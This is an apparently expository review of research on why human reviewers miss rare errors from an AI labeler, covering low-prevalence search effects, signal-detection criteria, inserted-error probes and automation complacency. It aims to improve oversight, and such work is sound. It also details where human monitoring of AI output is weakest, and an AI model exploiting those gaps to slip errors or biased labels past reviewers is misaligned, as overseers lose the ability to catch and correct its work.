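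The 27% figure is a poor forecast for paid reviewers because players lose little by missing an item in a game, and some rare items may also have been harder to recognize. The result still matters for label review because it concerns the frequency of each kind of item. A batch in which 2% of the labels are wrong may contain one kind of error that occurs only once in 5,000 labels. If reviewers behave like the players, they will miss that error more often than one would expect from the overall error rate.

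### What an accurate reviewer would do

A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should object less readily when errors are rare. Let *x* be the amount of evidence against a label, measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two bell curves. Evidence of this strength is *e*^(d′*x*) times as likely to come from a wrong label as from a correct one. If the prevalence is *p*, the odds that a label is wrong are *p*/(1 − *p*) before the reviewer reads it. After reading, they are

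*p*/(1 − *p*) · *e*^(d′*x*).

If a miss is exactly as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should object whenever these odds are greater than 1. That happens when *x* exceeds

*c* = ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / d′.

At 50% prevalence, the logarithm is zero and the best criterion is neutral. As errors become rarer, it becomes more conservative. The table shows the result for a reviewer with d′ = 2.

| Prevalence | Best *c* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Mistakes per 1,000 labels | Mistakes if the reviewer approves everything |
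|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% | 159 | 500 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% | 70 | 100 |
| 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 9.5 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 3.45 | 0.7% | under 0.001% | just under 1 | 1 |

When 1% of labels are wrong, a reviewer using the most accurate strategy catches one error in ten and makes 9.5 mistakes per 1,000 labels, compared with 10 for a reviewer who approves everything unread. A reviewer with a neutral criterion would catch 84% of the errors but make 159 mistakes, nearly all of them objections to correct labels. A team that judges its reviewers by overall accuracy therefore rewards them for approving almost everything.

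These numbers depend heavily on sensitivity. If better tools raised d′ from 2 to 4, the best hit rate at 1% prevalence would rise from 10% to 80%. Rarity does much more harm when errors are hard to tell from correct labels than when a reviewer can distinguish them by looking carefully.

The costs matter as well. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion becomes

*c* = [ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) − ln *k*] / d′.

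At 1% prevalence and d′ = 2, a reviewer who treats missing an error as 10 times as bad as disputing a correct label should catch 44% of errors and dispute 1.6% of correct labels. If a miss is 99 times as bad, its severity exactly offsets the rarity of errors, and the neutral criterion is best again. But reviewers respond to the consequences they face, which may differ from the consequences for the project.

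The radiologists' results suggest that a strong sense of how harmful a miss is can keep detection high. If missing a cancer and recalling a healthy woman were equally bad, the formula implies that readers as sensitive as they were in the clinic should have reported fewer than 1% of the cancers. They reported 70%, as though a miss were about 80 times as bad. Rarity still had some effect on them. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi et al., 2023) found that people detected rare targets better when those targets earned a larger reward, but that prevalence had the stronger influence when the two conflicted.

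People don't need to calculate odds to behave this way. In *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012), Schwark and colleagues propose that people follow a simpler rule and try to make equal numbers of misses and false alarms. With d′ = 2 and 1% prevalence, a reviewer who followed this rule would make about seven of each per 1,000 labels and catch 32% of the errors. That is more than the 10% caught by the accuracy-maximizing reviewer, but still far below 84%. To follow the rule, people need some idea of how many targets they have missed.

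### Stopping the search sooner

A criterion determines how people act on the evidence they have gathered, but when targets are rare, people also gather less evidence. Few people would spend a day looking for lions in Minneapolis, though they might on the Serengeti (an example from Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*).

The quitting threshold is the point at which someone gives up searching and answers "nothing here." Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, cite an eye-tracking experiment with 10% prevalence in which people had never looked at the target in 76% of their misses. In the other 24%, they looked straight at it but failed to identify it. In security screening too, people look at fewer objects and answer "absent" faster as prevalence falls, according to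 *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

People can stop searching much sooner when targets are rare. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) had volunteers look for a faint letter T in visual noise. When 4% of the images contained the letter, people took an average of 13.5 seconds to decide it was absent. When extra images raised the prevalence to 44%, they took 22.8 seconds.

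In label review, quitting early means reading only part of the material. If an answer contains an invented quotation in its seventh paragraph, a reviewer who stops after the fourth has seen no evidence of the error, so lowering their threshold for flagging errors won't help them catch it. Similarly, a reviewer who reads a program without running it has no evidence of errors that appear only when it runs.

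Early quitting can't be the whole explanation. Becker and colleagues had some participants watch letters drift across a screen for 24 minutes and press a key whenever they noticed a target. Participants couldn't end a search early, because the task had no separate images and no "absent" response. But detection was worse at 10% prevalence than at 40%, by about as much as for still images.

Some misses may simply be keying mistakes. In 2007 Fleck and Mitroff reported that people searching for rare targets often knew they had seen one but had already pressed the wrong key. When participants could correct their last response, they caught these mistakes. However, Peltier and Becker, like other researchers, found that people missed rare targets more often even when they could correct themselves. Chen and Howe suggest that hasty key presses matter mainly in simple searches with few items. An undo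 button would be easy to add to a review tool, but it probably wouldn't help much with long or difficult items.

Making people search longer has also had disappointing results. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several failed attempts to reduce this effect, including a forced delay before responding and a display that showed people the areas they had not yet looked at. A minimum reading time for each label resembles the forced delay, and a reviewer can wait out the timer without reading. Evidence on adding a second searcher is mixed. In one set of experiments, when one person missed a target, the other usually missed it too, but a later study found that using two readers reduced the effect.

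### The 2026 meta-analysis

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) gives the best summary of the size of the effect. It combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, each between low target prevalence (1% to 30%) and medium prevalence (40% to 60%).

The criterion was much more conservative at low prevalence, with an average difference of *g* = −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). The sign is negative because the researchers subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium-prevalence one. Hedges' *g* measures a difference in units of the standard deviation of participants' scores, so 1.80 is a very large effect, but it is not a change of 1.80 in *c* and doesn't convert directly into a hit rate. Sensitivity showed no reliable change (*g* = 0.13, with an interval that included zero).

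The shift did not differ detectably between novices and professionals, or among medical images, baggage and letters. Hiring experts to review labels may therefore raise sensitivity without removing the reluctance to object. The shift was larger when the gap in prevalence was larger, and it increased by 0.97 when participants learned after every image whether they had been right.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Caruso and colleagues estimate that almost any similar study would find a shift in the same direction. But smaller studies reported larger shifts. This can happen when journals reject small studies with weak results, though the researchers think differences between the experiments are a more likely explanation. They also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

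The more serious gap for AI labels is that few experiments have tested prevalence below 1%, where the error rate of a very good labeler might lie. Most of the low-prevalence conditions used between 2% and 5%, and extrapolating from them gives conflicting answers. Caruso and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship, which implies that a drop in prevalence from 2% to 0.1% would increase the shift by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. On the logarithmic curve from Airport Scanner, the same drop would lower detection nearly as much as the drop from 50% to 2%. The formula for the best criterion and the only large dataset on very rare targets are both closer to the logarithmic curve, but neither involves people reading text.

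### When nobody tells reviewers whether they were right

Several experiments have found that the low-prevalence effect shrinks or disappears without feedback. Most label review provides no immediate feedback, which weakens the case for the second premise.

Caruso and colleagues describe drivers looking for road hazards, people deciding whether two photographs showed the same stranger, and novices and experts identifying cancerous blood cells. When targets were rare, all of these groups became more conservative about reporting one if they received feedback, but showed no reliable shift without it. Caruso and colleagues suggest that feedback has this effect because it makes the rarity of targets obvious. Nearly every message confirms that there was nothing to find, so people stop expecting targets.

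In some classification tasks, people instead widen a category as examples of it become rarer, an effect called prevalence-induced concept change. In 2018, Levari and colleagues asked participants to sort colored dots, threatening and non-threatening faces, and ethical and unethical proposals for scientific experiments. As the target category became rarer, participants began to include ambiguous cases that they would previously have left out. One explanation is that people who keep answering "no" start to doubt their idea of what they are looking for, and so they widen it. Later experiments by Lyu and colleagues found that people widened the category when they received no feedback but became more conservative when they did.

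Reviewing labels is more like judging written proposals than searching for a letter T. If reviewers behaved like Levari's participants, their definition of a wrong label would broaden as the labeler improved, and they would object to things they used to let pass, such as clumsy phrasing or a debatable preference. They would catch more borderline errors but also dispute more correct labels. A reviewer whose definition of factual error had broadened might still miss an error unrelated to facts.

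A lack of feedback may not protect reviewers from missing rare errors. When researchers withheld feedback in realistic search tasks, participants were no longer reluctant to report targets, but they did not reliably broaden what they counted as a target. In a study of skin lesions, the broadening was weak. The radiologists described earlier had little feedback in the clinic, yet they missed more cancers there than in the laboratory. They already knew from years of practice that cancer is rare. A label reviewer may likewise know from the instructions or the labeler's published accuracy that errors are rare, and might become reluctant to object even without feedback.

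Label reviewers can also end up hearing about their false alarms but never about their misses, because someone else often checks the labels they object to, while the wrong labels they approve go unnoticed. Schwark and colleagues propose that people try to keep the two numbers equal. If so, reviewers who get this feedback should object less and less. The experiments described here did not test this arrangement, but they did test its opposite. Schwark and colleagues falsely told participants that they had missed targets, and detection of real ones improved. In a mammogram task by Kunar and colleagues, exaggerated reports of misses pushed people past the neutral point and made them too ready to report a cancer.

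Some searches show no effect of rarity simply because the task is easy. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, Nakashima and colleagues (2013) found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices. They note that their task was fairly easy and produced few errors overall. This fits the calculation above, in which rarity has a much smaller effect when sensitivity is high.

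Rarity is therefore most harmful when errors are subtle and reviewers have good reason to expect none. Reviewers seem to have good reason when their team knows the labeler's accuracy and judges them on their own accuracy, but less so when they have no idea how common errors are.

### Making errors seem more common

If reviewers miss errors because they expect few, adding more errors might help. Wolfe and colleagues tried this in 2007 with simulated baggage. According to Chen and Howe, participants practiced on 300 images, half of which contained a target, and then searched 1,000 images without feedback, 2% of which contained a target. Ten bursts of 40 extra images interrupted this search. Half of the images in each burst contained a target, and participants received feedback on every image in the burst.

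With the bursts of artificial targets, participants missed no more targets at 2% prevalence than at 50%. They also made more false alarms, and their sensitivity hardly changed, so the bursts had mainly made them more willing to report a target. Similar bursts for airport screeners and for specialists who examine cervical smears improved sensitivity as well. The benefit fades within a few dozen images, so the bursts have to be frequent. In Wolfe's design, they added 40% to the workload and used 200 artificial targets to help people find 20 real ones.

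Many breast-screening programs have two people read every mammogram. Chen and Howe tested using a single reader and filling the time saved with extra images that always contained a target, which raised the overall prevalence of targets to 44%. They told participants about the extra images in advance because a hospital could not deceive its radiologists. Participants found more targets but also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing gain in sensitivity over two readers and concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

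The January 2026 study by Becker and colleagues looked at how similar inserted targets must be to the real ones. In the first of four experiments, 102 students searched for a T among slightly misshapen Ls, with a T in 10% of the images. The researchers added 50 images with feedback, either in one burst in the middle or scattered throughout as "probes" that always contained a target. Both methods improved detection of the real targets about equally, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

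In the second experiment, 160 students looked for two targets at once, a T among Ls and an O among Qs. The two targets were equally common in the real images but not always in the probes. When all the probes showed one target, detection of that target improved the most, and detection of the other did not improve. Detection improved a little for a target that appeared in 20% of the probes and more for one that appeared in 80%.

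The third experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 students to find out why. Overall detection rose from 68% to 76% when there were probes. Participants looked in different places but didn't inspect more items before giving up. If the probes usually contained an O, participants looked first at the Qs, and this preference lasted for about 12 glances. The share of targets they never looked at fell from 18% to 13%, while the share they looked at but failed to recognize did not change reliably.

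In the fourth experiment, some of the 81 participants received no feedback on the probes. They still got better at detecting the more frequently probed target, so Becker and colleagues concluded that probes work mainly by making a particular target seem more common. Feedback still seemed to help with the target that appeared in few probes, because detection of that target improved only in the group that received feedback.

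Another possibility is to change the question reviewers are asked. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which the low-prevalence effect disappeared when people only had to pick the item that most resembled a target, instead of deciding whether a target was present. The effect returned when other researchers had people then decide whether the item they had picked was a target. A reviewer could pick the most suspicious label out of ten, but someone would still have to decide whether it was wrong.

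Choosing reviewers carefully may also help, because people differ greatly in how well they find rare targets. Peltier and Becker cite a study of 40 people in which three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. In their own study of 141 students, performance at 50% target prevalence correlated at 0.67 with performance at 10%. If the same is true of label review, a short test with many errors could help identify people who would do well when errors are rare.

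### Errors whose form nobody knows

To insert errors, a team has to decide what an error looks like. It can swap the preferred and rejected answers, add an invented fact to a summary, or give a high score to an answer that ignores the instructions. The experiments suggest that reviewers would then get better at finding these kinds of errors, but they give much less reason to expect improvement on kinds that nobody thought to insert.

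How far the benefit spreads is still uncertain. Becker's experiments deliberately used letters and shapes with little in common. In Wolfe's baggage experiment, the bursts helped even though they showed different guns and knives from the ones participants later had to find. In another of Wolfe's experiments, frequently showing one kind of tool helped people find a rarer kind, but frequently showing a water bottle did not help them find a gun. Becker and colleagues think varied examples might improve detection across a whole category, such as weapons, but say this needs testing. Wrong labels are a broader category than weapons and may share no visible feature.

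Inserted errors could also draw attention away from unfamiliar ones. Students whose probes usually contained an O looked first at the wrong half of the display when the target was a T. Students did not reliably miss more of the targets that never appeared in the probes, so there is no good evidence of harm. But they had unlimited time to search. A reviewer with a minute for each label might use all of it to check facts and never consider whether the labeler favors one company's products.

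A team can still make reviewers more willing to object even if it doesn't know what the errors look like. But this helps only if the reviewer has noticed something wrong with the label. When a few biased preferences are scattered among thousands of sound ones, each may look like a reasonable judgment.

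## Why people watch reliable automation less closely

Reviewers learn how accurate an AI labeler is partly by working with it. After several hundred labels without an obvious mistake, someone who used to open every linked document may open only one in five. Psychologists call this automation complacency. The argument's third premise, that reviewers become less likely to catch an error as the labeler becomes more reliable, depends on it.

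The third premise overlaps with the second because a more reliable labeler always makes errors rarer. An experiment that makes a machine more reliable may therefore only reproduce the low-prevalence effect. Complacency is a separate cause only if it depends on something besides the rarity of errors, such as how consistent the machine's accuracy has been or what else people have to do at the same time.

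### Complacency, bias, trust and time

Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find that most definitions of complacency share three parts: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result, usually by missing a failure.

Suppose a team's guidelines require reviewers to compare every quotation with its source. A reviewer who compares only one in five, and so lets an invented quotation into the dataset, has been complacent. A reviewer who opens the source but misreads it has made a mistake without being complacent. Someone who skips the sources when every label happens to be right doesn't meet the definition either, though their habits are just as risky.

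Automation bias means following an automated suggestion instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. A reviewer might read two summaries carefully and prefer the first, then see that the labeler chose the second and conclude that they must have missed something. This reviewer has done all the checking the guidelines require. If they switch to the second summary and the labeler is wrong, they make an error of commission, which means following wrong advice. An error of omission means failing to act because the machine gave no warning.

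*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review, concludes that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention plays a central role in both. If a reviewer glances at an answer, sees that the labeler gave it 9 out of 10 and approves the score, either term would fit.

Trust is an attitude and complacency is a behavior, so people can show one without the other. A reviewer may consider the labeler excellent and still open every source because the guidelines require it. Another may distrust it but skip the sources because the batch is due soon. Merritt and colleagues likewise note that workload can draw people's attention away from a machine even when they don't trust it much.

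People's trust in a machine also does not always follow changes in its reliability. In an experiment described in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, an automated aid's reliability changed from block to block. People's performance rose and fell with the aid's reliability, but their trust depended on how reliable the aid had been at the start, and it declined in both groups. Asking reviewers how much they trust a labeler is therefore a poor way to find out how closely they check it.

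Unlike complacency, the vigilance decrement doesn't depend on how reliable the labeler has been. A reviewer who opens every source in the first twenty minutes and few in the second hour may be showing a vigilance decrement. To demonstrate complacency, a researcher would have to compare two reviewers at the same point in a session and find that the one with the more reliable labeler checks less.

### Steady and changing reliability

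In the classic comparison of this kind, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had people operate a flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants had to steer by hand to stay on a target, manage the aircraft's fuel, and supervise an automated routine that monitored the gauges for malfunctions, all at the same time. When the routine missed a malfunction, participants had to notice it on the gauges and respond themselves.

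The researchers defined the routine's reliability as the percentage of malfunctions it detected. At the high setting it detected 14 of every 16 malfunctions (87.5%), and at the low setting it detected 9 (about 56%). The routine stayed at the high or low setting for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for the others.

Participants who monitored an automated routine with constant reliability caught 33% of its failures, while those whose routine changed in reliability caught 82%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. Both groups had worked equally long, so time on task cannot explain the gap.

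The rarity of failures doesn't easily explain it either. A routine that spends half its time at each setting has an average reliability midway between the two, so participants with changing reliability saw more failures than people at the constant high setting but fewer than people at the constant low one. The better explanation is that people kept checking because the machine's performance shifted every ten minutes, and they couldn't settle on how much supervision it needed.

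The difference is much larger than the usual vigilance decrement. If it came entirely from failures that people never looked at, the constant group looked about 40% as often as the other group (33 ÷ 82). A reviewer who catches 84% of wrong labels when checking properly would catch about 34% if they checked only 40% as often.

But the main result is about how steady the automation's accuracy was, while the third premise is about how high it is. The 33% figure combines people whose automation was constantly good with people whose automation was constantly poor. A labeler that stays at 99% accuracy for months resembles the constant condition, so the result is a reason to doubt that reviewers will catch its errors. It gives no reason to expect that they would check more closely if the labeler stayed at 90%.

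Merritt and colleagues cite another experiment that does bear on the level of reliability. People detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, as the third premise predicts. But even with unreliable automation, they detected fewer problems than people who did the whole job by hand, so having a machine go first seems to make people miss more problems regardless of how good the machine is.

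### When checking is the only task

Parasuraman and colleagues also had people supervise the routine with nothing else to do. These participants caught nearly all of its failures, regardless of whether its reliability was constant or changing. The 2010 review concluded from findings like these that complacency occurs under "multiple-task load", when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

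The most serious objection to the third premise is that complacency may require a competing task, such as steering an aircraft, and a full-time reviewer has none. If it does, someone who only checks labels should check a labeler that is right 99% of the time as carefully as one that is right 90% of the time, apart from any effect of errors being rarer.

The single-task result may not apply to reviewing labels, though. Gauges are easy to read, and participants who had only gauges to watch missed almost nothing, so the automation's reliability could make little difference to their performance. Wrong labels are often hard to recognize even at full attention, and a reviewer who skips a source or reads an answer only once could easily miss more of them.

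Label review may also involve competing tasks. A reviewer might have to read a long prompt, two answers and several pages of guidelines, and write a reason for every objection. There is often also a quota, such as 60 labels an hour, so extra time spent on one label leaves less for the others. In the flight simulator, steering required constant action and produced visible results, while watching the gauges usually produced nothing. Meeting a quota could work like steering if the team counts finished labels but doesn't record how carefully anyone read them. This is an inference from the experiments, which did not test it.

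Putting the labeler's output in the middle of the screen is unlikely to help much. Merritt and colleagues describe two attempts to eliminate complacency by moving the automated display to the center, and neither worked. People can look straight at a display while thinking about their other tasks.

A recent experiment comes closer to stream approval. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 people supervised an autopilot for about 90 minutes and marked each of its actions as correct or incorrect. The autopilot changed one of four flight parameters at a time, and an action was correct if the change went in the same direction as the previous one. For example, if altitude had just gone up, an increase in speed was correct and a decrease was incorrect. Participants therefore had to notice each change, remember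 the previous one and compare the two.

The wait between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds. After longer waits, participants responded more slowly and moved their eyes around the display less. Their eye movements also changed over the 90-minute session, but in a different pattern, which suggests that disengaging during a long wait is different from tiring over a session. People can therefore disengage from a machine they are supervising even when they have no other task.

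Ficarella and colleagues reported an effect on response speed, and a slow response does no harm when a label stays on the screen. Their experiment also didn't compare more and less reliable autopilots. The result is encouraging in one respect for stream approval, which requires a decision on every label and so leaves no long waits. But a reviewer of a very good labeler presses "approve" nearly every time, and repeating the same key press may not keep the reviewer engaged.

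### Machines that fail once or twice

Even at its high-reliability setting, the routine in the 1993 experiment missed one malfunction in eight, which would be a very poor record for a modern labeler. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. When people had other tasks to do, only about half of them caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes, and fewer caught it when it came in the last ten.

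Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, tested a system whose reliability was closer to that of a good labeler. For 40 minutes, 73 people monitored three automated search feeds that made only two errors. The system once failed to report something it should have (an automation miss) and once reported something that wasn't there (an automation false alarm).

Only 34% of the 73 participants identified the automation miss, while 67% identified the false alarm. Those who caught the errors had looked longer at the central feed and returned to it more often, which fits the idea that detection depends on how much people check.

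Trust fell among participants who noticed the failures and rose among those who didn't. If the same happens with labels, complacency could reinforce itself, because a reviewer who approves a wrong label thinks it is correct and gives the labeler credit for it. Reviewers who check least would then have the highest opinion of the labeler.

The experiment shows that people often miss the failures of a nearly perfect system, but it doesn't show that they miss them because the system is nearly perfect. Everyone used the same system, so the results can't be compared with those from a less reliable one. Some participants might have missed the same two errors even if the system had made twenty others.

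A 2026 driving study has a similar limitation. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, people supervised a reliable driving system on repeated simulated trips, and the system failed at the end of the last one. Of 22 drivers, 19 intervened only after they had passed a speed limit sign and were over the limit. Eight of those 19 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two drivers hit the obstacle. The drivers' trust had risen slightly over the early trips and then leveled off. The study had no first-trip failure for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from the system's good record and how much from surprise.

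### Which kind of failure a wrong label resembles

The gap between 34% and 67% matters because only one of the two errors shows people where to look. A false alarm points to a particular place, and anyone who looks there can see that it is false. When the automation misses something, nothing on the display indicates the miss, so someone has to be searching independently, in the right place, at the right time.

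Some wrong labels are clearly either false alarms or automation misses. Suppose a labeler screens answers for dangerous content and people review only the answers it flags. If the labeler flags a harmless answer, the error is a false alarm, and a reviewer will probably clear the answer. If it fails to flag a dangerous answer, the error is an automation miss, and no reviewer sees the answer.

A wrong preference label resembles both a false alarm and an automation miss. Like a false alarm, it is a definite claim ("the second summary is better") that a reviewer can test against the texts on the screen. But alarms from a good system attract attention because they are unusual. A preference labeler labels every item in the same format, whether it is right or wrong, so a wrong label stands out no more than a miss does.

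A wrong label is like a false alarm for a reviewer who tests each claim, but like an automation miss for one who waits for something to look odd. This suggests that the lower figure is the better guide to a complacent reviewer, though neither percentage is a forecast for label review.

Failures of omission are also a problem for tools meant to direct attention. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people a simulated air traffic control task with one or both of two aids. The first aid highlighted aircraft on course for a conflict or a near miss and left people to deal with them. The second resolved conflicts by itself. Each participant experienced a single failure.

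| Aids provided | What failed | Share of people who missed the failure, compared with automatic resolution alone |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic resolution | Automatic resolution | (baseline) |
| Highlighting and automatic resolution | Automatic resolution only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and automatic resolution | Both | 15 percentage points higher |
| Highlighting | Highlighting | 42 percentage points higher |

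Highlighting helped people catch the other aid's failure, and they caught it 23.6 seconds sooner. When the highlighting itself failed, people did much worse, apparently because they had relied on it to decide where to look. All the comparisons are with automatic resolution, so they don't show how people would have done with no aid.

Many review tools include something like the highlighting aid, such as a mark on labels the labeler is unsure about. Bowden's results suggest that such marks would help reviewers as long as most wrong labels are marked. An unmarked wrong label might be harder to catch than if the tool marked nothing.

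People in Bowden's experiment were most likely to miss the failure of the aid that did less, which complicates a common generalization about automation. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, who found that as machines take over more of a job, routine performance improves and workload falls, but people understand the situation less well and cope worse when they have to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. It implies that an aid that only highlights should be safer than one that acts.

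### Experiments in which reliability made little difference

The most direct evidence against the third premise comes from several of the researchers who built the near-perfect system. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people monitor three automated displays at once, which were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time. Participants detected failures about equally well on all three. They did worse when their workload was higher, and they overlooked automation misses about 2.5 times as often as false alarms.

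Eye tracking showed that people divided their attention almost equally among the displays, though they should have looked less at the 95% reliable display if people check reliable machines less. Failures on that display were also one-sixth as common as on the least reliable one (5% against 30%), so the low-prevalence effect should have reduced detection too.

Foroughi and colleagues attribute the result to "system-wide trust", meaning that people form one opinion of the whole system instead of a separate opinion of each part. Everyone saw the same mixture of displays, with an average reliability of about 83%, and may have checked all three at the rate that seemed right for the mixture. If so, the experiment doesn't show that reliability is irrelevant. Testing the third premise would require giving different people systems with different overall reliability.

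A labeler may be excellent at ranking summaries but poor at judging computer code. If reviewers form a single, system-wide opinion of it, they will check the code labels too little and the summary labels more than necessary. The same would be true of any topic on which an otherwise accurate labeler is unusually bad.

*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) tested whether people's minds wander more when a machine is reliable. Sixteen volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA supervised an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles. Each person did two 50-minute sessions on different days. The autopilot turned the wrong way at 27 of 67 groups of obstacles (40%) in one session and at 5 (7%) in the other. In the 7% session, the first error came after about 18 minutes.

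Roughly every two minutes, participants answered a question on a second screen about what they had been thinking. About 30% of their answers in the first ten minutes described something unrelated to the task, such as a memory or a meal, compared with 47% in the last ten minutes. The autopilot's reliability had no detectable effect on how often their minds wandered, although the researchers had predicted that it would increase mind-wandering. Participants did trust the reliable autopilot more and found it less demanding to supervise.

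With only 16 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also measured mind wandering, but a reviewer can focus entirely on the labels without opening the sources. Even so, the result undermines the explanation that people become complacent because a good record lets their minds wander. In this experiment, participants' minds wandered more as time passed, whether the autopilot was reliable or not.

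People don't always defer to machines. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes people who searched for undersea threats with a good but imperfect aid. They had to judge its reliability from experience. They accepted about 25% of its wrong cues and rejected about 20% of its right ones. For someone reviewing labels, these figures would mean a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, which gives a d′ of about 1.5 and a *c* of about 0.1. This criterion is nearly neutral, so these people showed no strong tendency to approve. Their trust in the aid fell over repeated sessions.

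*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, a 2026 analysis, suggests the opposite. It uses data from 60 people whose aid began at 75% or 90% accuracy, then lost 0%, 5% or 10% without any announcement. Participants could report that something had gone wrong, and they reported small losses less often when the aid had started at 90%. After 80 and 100 trials, it still took a larger loss for half of them to report a problem when the aid had started at 90%.

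Statistically, the opposite would make more sense, because five additional errors should be easier to notice in the more accurate aid. An aid that is right 75% of the time makes an average of 25 errors in 100 trials, with a standard deviation of about 4, while one that is right 90% of the time makes an average of 10, with a standard deviation of 3. The participants seem to have given the more accurate aid the benefit of the doubt, at least while the loss of accuracy was small. Their reports also increased more steeply with the size of the loss when the aid had started at 90%, which suggests that high initial accuracy delays suspicion but doesn't prevent it.

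This is some of the clearest evidence that a good record matters in itself, but it is about noticing that an aid has got worse overall, not that a particular answer is wrong. A reviewer might correct several labels in an afternoon without concluding that the labeler has changed.

The experiments support a narrower premise than the argument's, which is that people who have several things to do often miss the failures of a machine whose performance has been steady. It is much less certain that each further improvement in the machine makes them miss more. None of the experiments compared a machine that was right 99% of the time with one that was right 99.9% of the time, which is the kind of difference that matters for AI labelers, and only experiments with real labels can show what reviewers do.

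### Complacency as an explanation of accidents

Some researchers doubt that complacency explains anything. The word became common in accident investigations, where it is easy to misuse. An investigator may conclude that a crew was complacent because they overlooked a failure, and then cite complacency as the cause.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example of a folk model, a familiar idea that sounds scientific but explains little. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no observation can prove them false, and that people apply them to situations the models weren't designed for. They recommended paying less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to what people do.

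In 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to this and similar criticism. They argued that researchers can measure situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), mental workload and trust through behavior, bodily signals and people's own reports. They also argued that these states are distinct from performance and need not be inferred from it, and that theories about them make predictions that could prove false. But their defense centered on those three states, and it applies to complacency mainly because complacency is connected with trust.

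The critics have a point about the three-part definition. Its third part is the missed failure, so using it to explain a missed failure is circular. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge this and mention a solution, which is to define complacency by comparing how often people check with how often they should. Eye tracking makes this comparison possible. In one study they cite, people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process.

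The criticism weakens the experiments less than the accident reports. Parasuraman and colleagues set the automation's reliability before anyone had missed anything, and found that constant reliability led to more missed failures. That finding doesn't depend on the word "complacency". But it doesn't establish that people missed failures because they checked less, which requires measuring checking separately.

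A labeling team can apply the same discipline. Calling a reviewer complacent because a wrong label got through doesn't explain why it got through. A log of whether the reviewer opened the source, scrolled to the end of the answer or ran the code can let the team distinguish a reviewer who didn't look from one who looked and judged wrongly, and the two need different help. The team also needs a standard for how much checking is enough, because checking less may be reasonable when a labeler is very good.

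### Experience, instructions and deliberate variation

Hiring experienced people doesn't solve the problem. The 2010 review found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice cannot overcome it. This makes sense if complacency comes from competing demands, since experience with a dependable machine mostly provides more evidence that it is dependable. The review also found automation bias in both individuals and teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. Telling reviewers in the guidelines to stay critical is therefore unlikely to achieve much.

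Information about the machine may reduce complacency more than general warnings do. Merritt and colleagues cite research in which complacency was more likely when people had no explanation of a reliable aid's behavior. For reviewers, a useful explanation might be a list of topics the labeler has gotten wrong before. The list would give them a reason to check some labels more closely than others, which participants in the 2019 experiment did not do on their own. It could also lead them to neglect topics that aren't on it.

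A team could try to select people who are less prone to complacency. Merritt and colleagues developed a ten-item questionnaire for this purpose and tested it on 475 people online. Answers to the monitoring questions correlated with how often people said they would check automated systems in imagined situations (|r| = 0.42). But the researchers did not observe anyone checking, and people may not check as often as they say they would.

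There is better evidence for changing the task than for changing the people. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had participants temporarily do the automated task by hand. Once the automation resumed, participants were better at catching its failures. The researchers compared handing the task back on a schedule, based on a model of when monitoring was likely to decline, with handing it back according to each participant's actual performance. Both methods improved monitoring.

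The equivalent in label review would be a block in which reviewers see the prompt and the answers but no AI label, and choose for themselves. Such blocks cost as much as human labeling, but they give the team independent judgments to compare with the AI's labels.

The 1993 experiment suggests varying the machine's reliability as well. A team could alternate between labelers of different quality, or add known errors to some blocks and not others, rather than make a production labeler worse every ten minutes. Inserted errors may help partly because they vary the reliability, not just because of their number. If so, 50 errors in irregular clusters might keep reviewers more alert than 50 spread evenly through the day. Becker and colleagues found no advantage for a single burst over scattered probes, but their participants had no machine whose record could reassure them.

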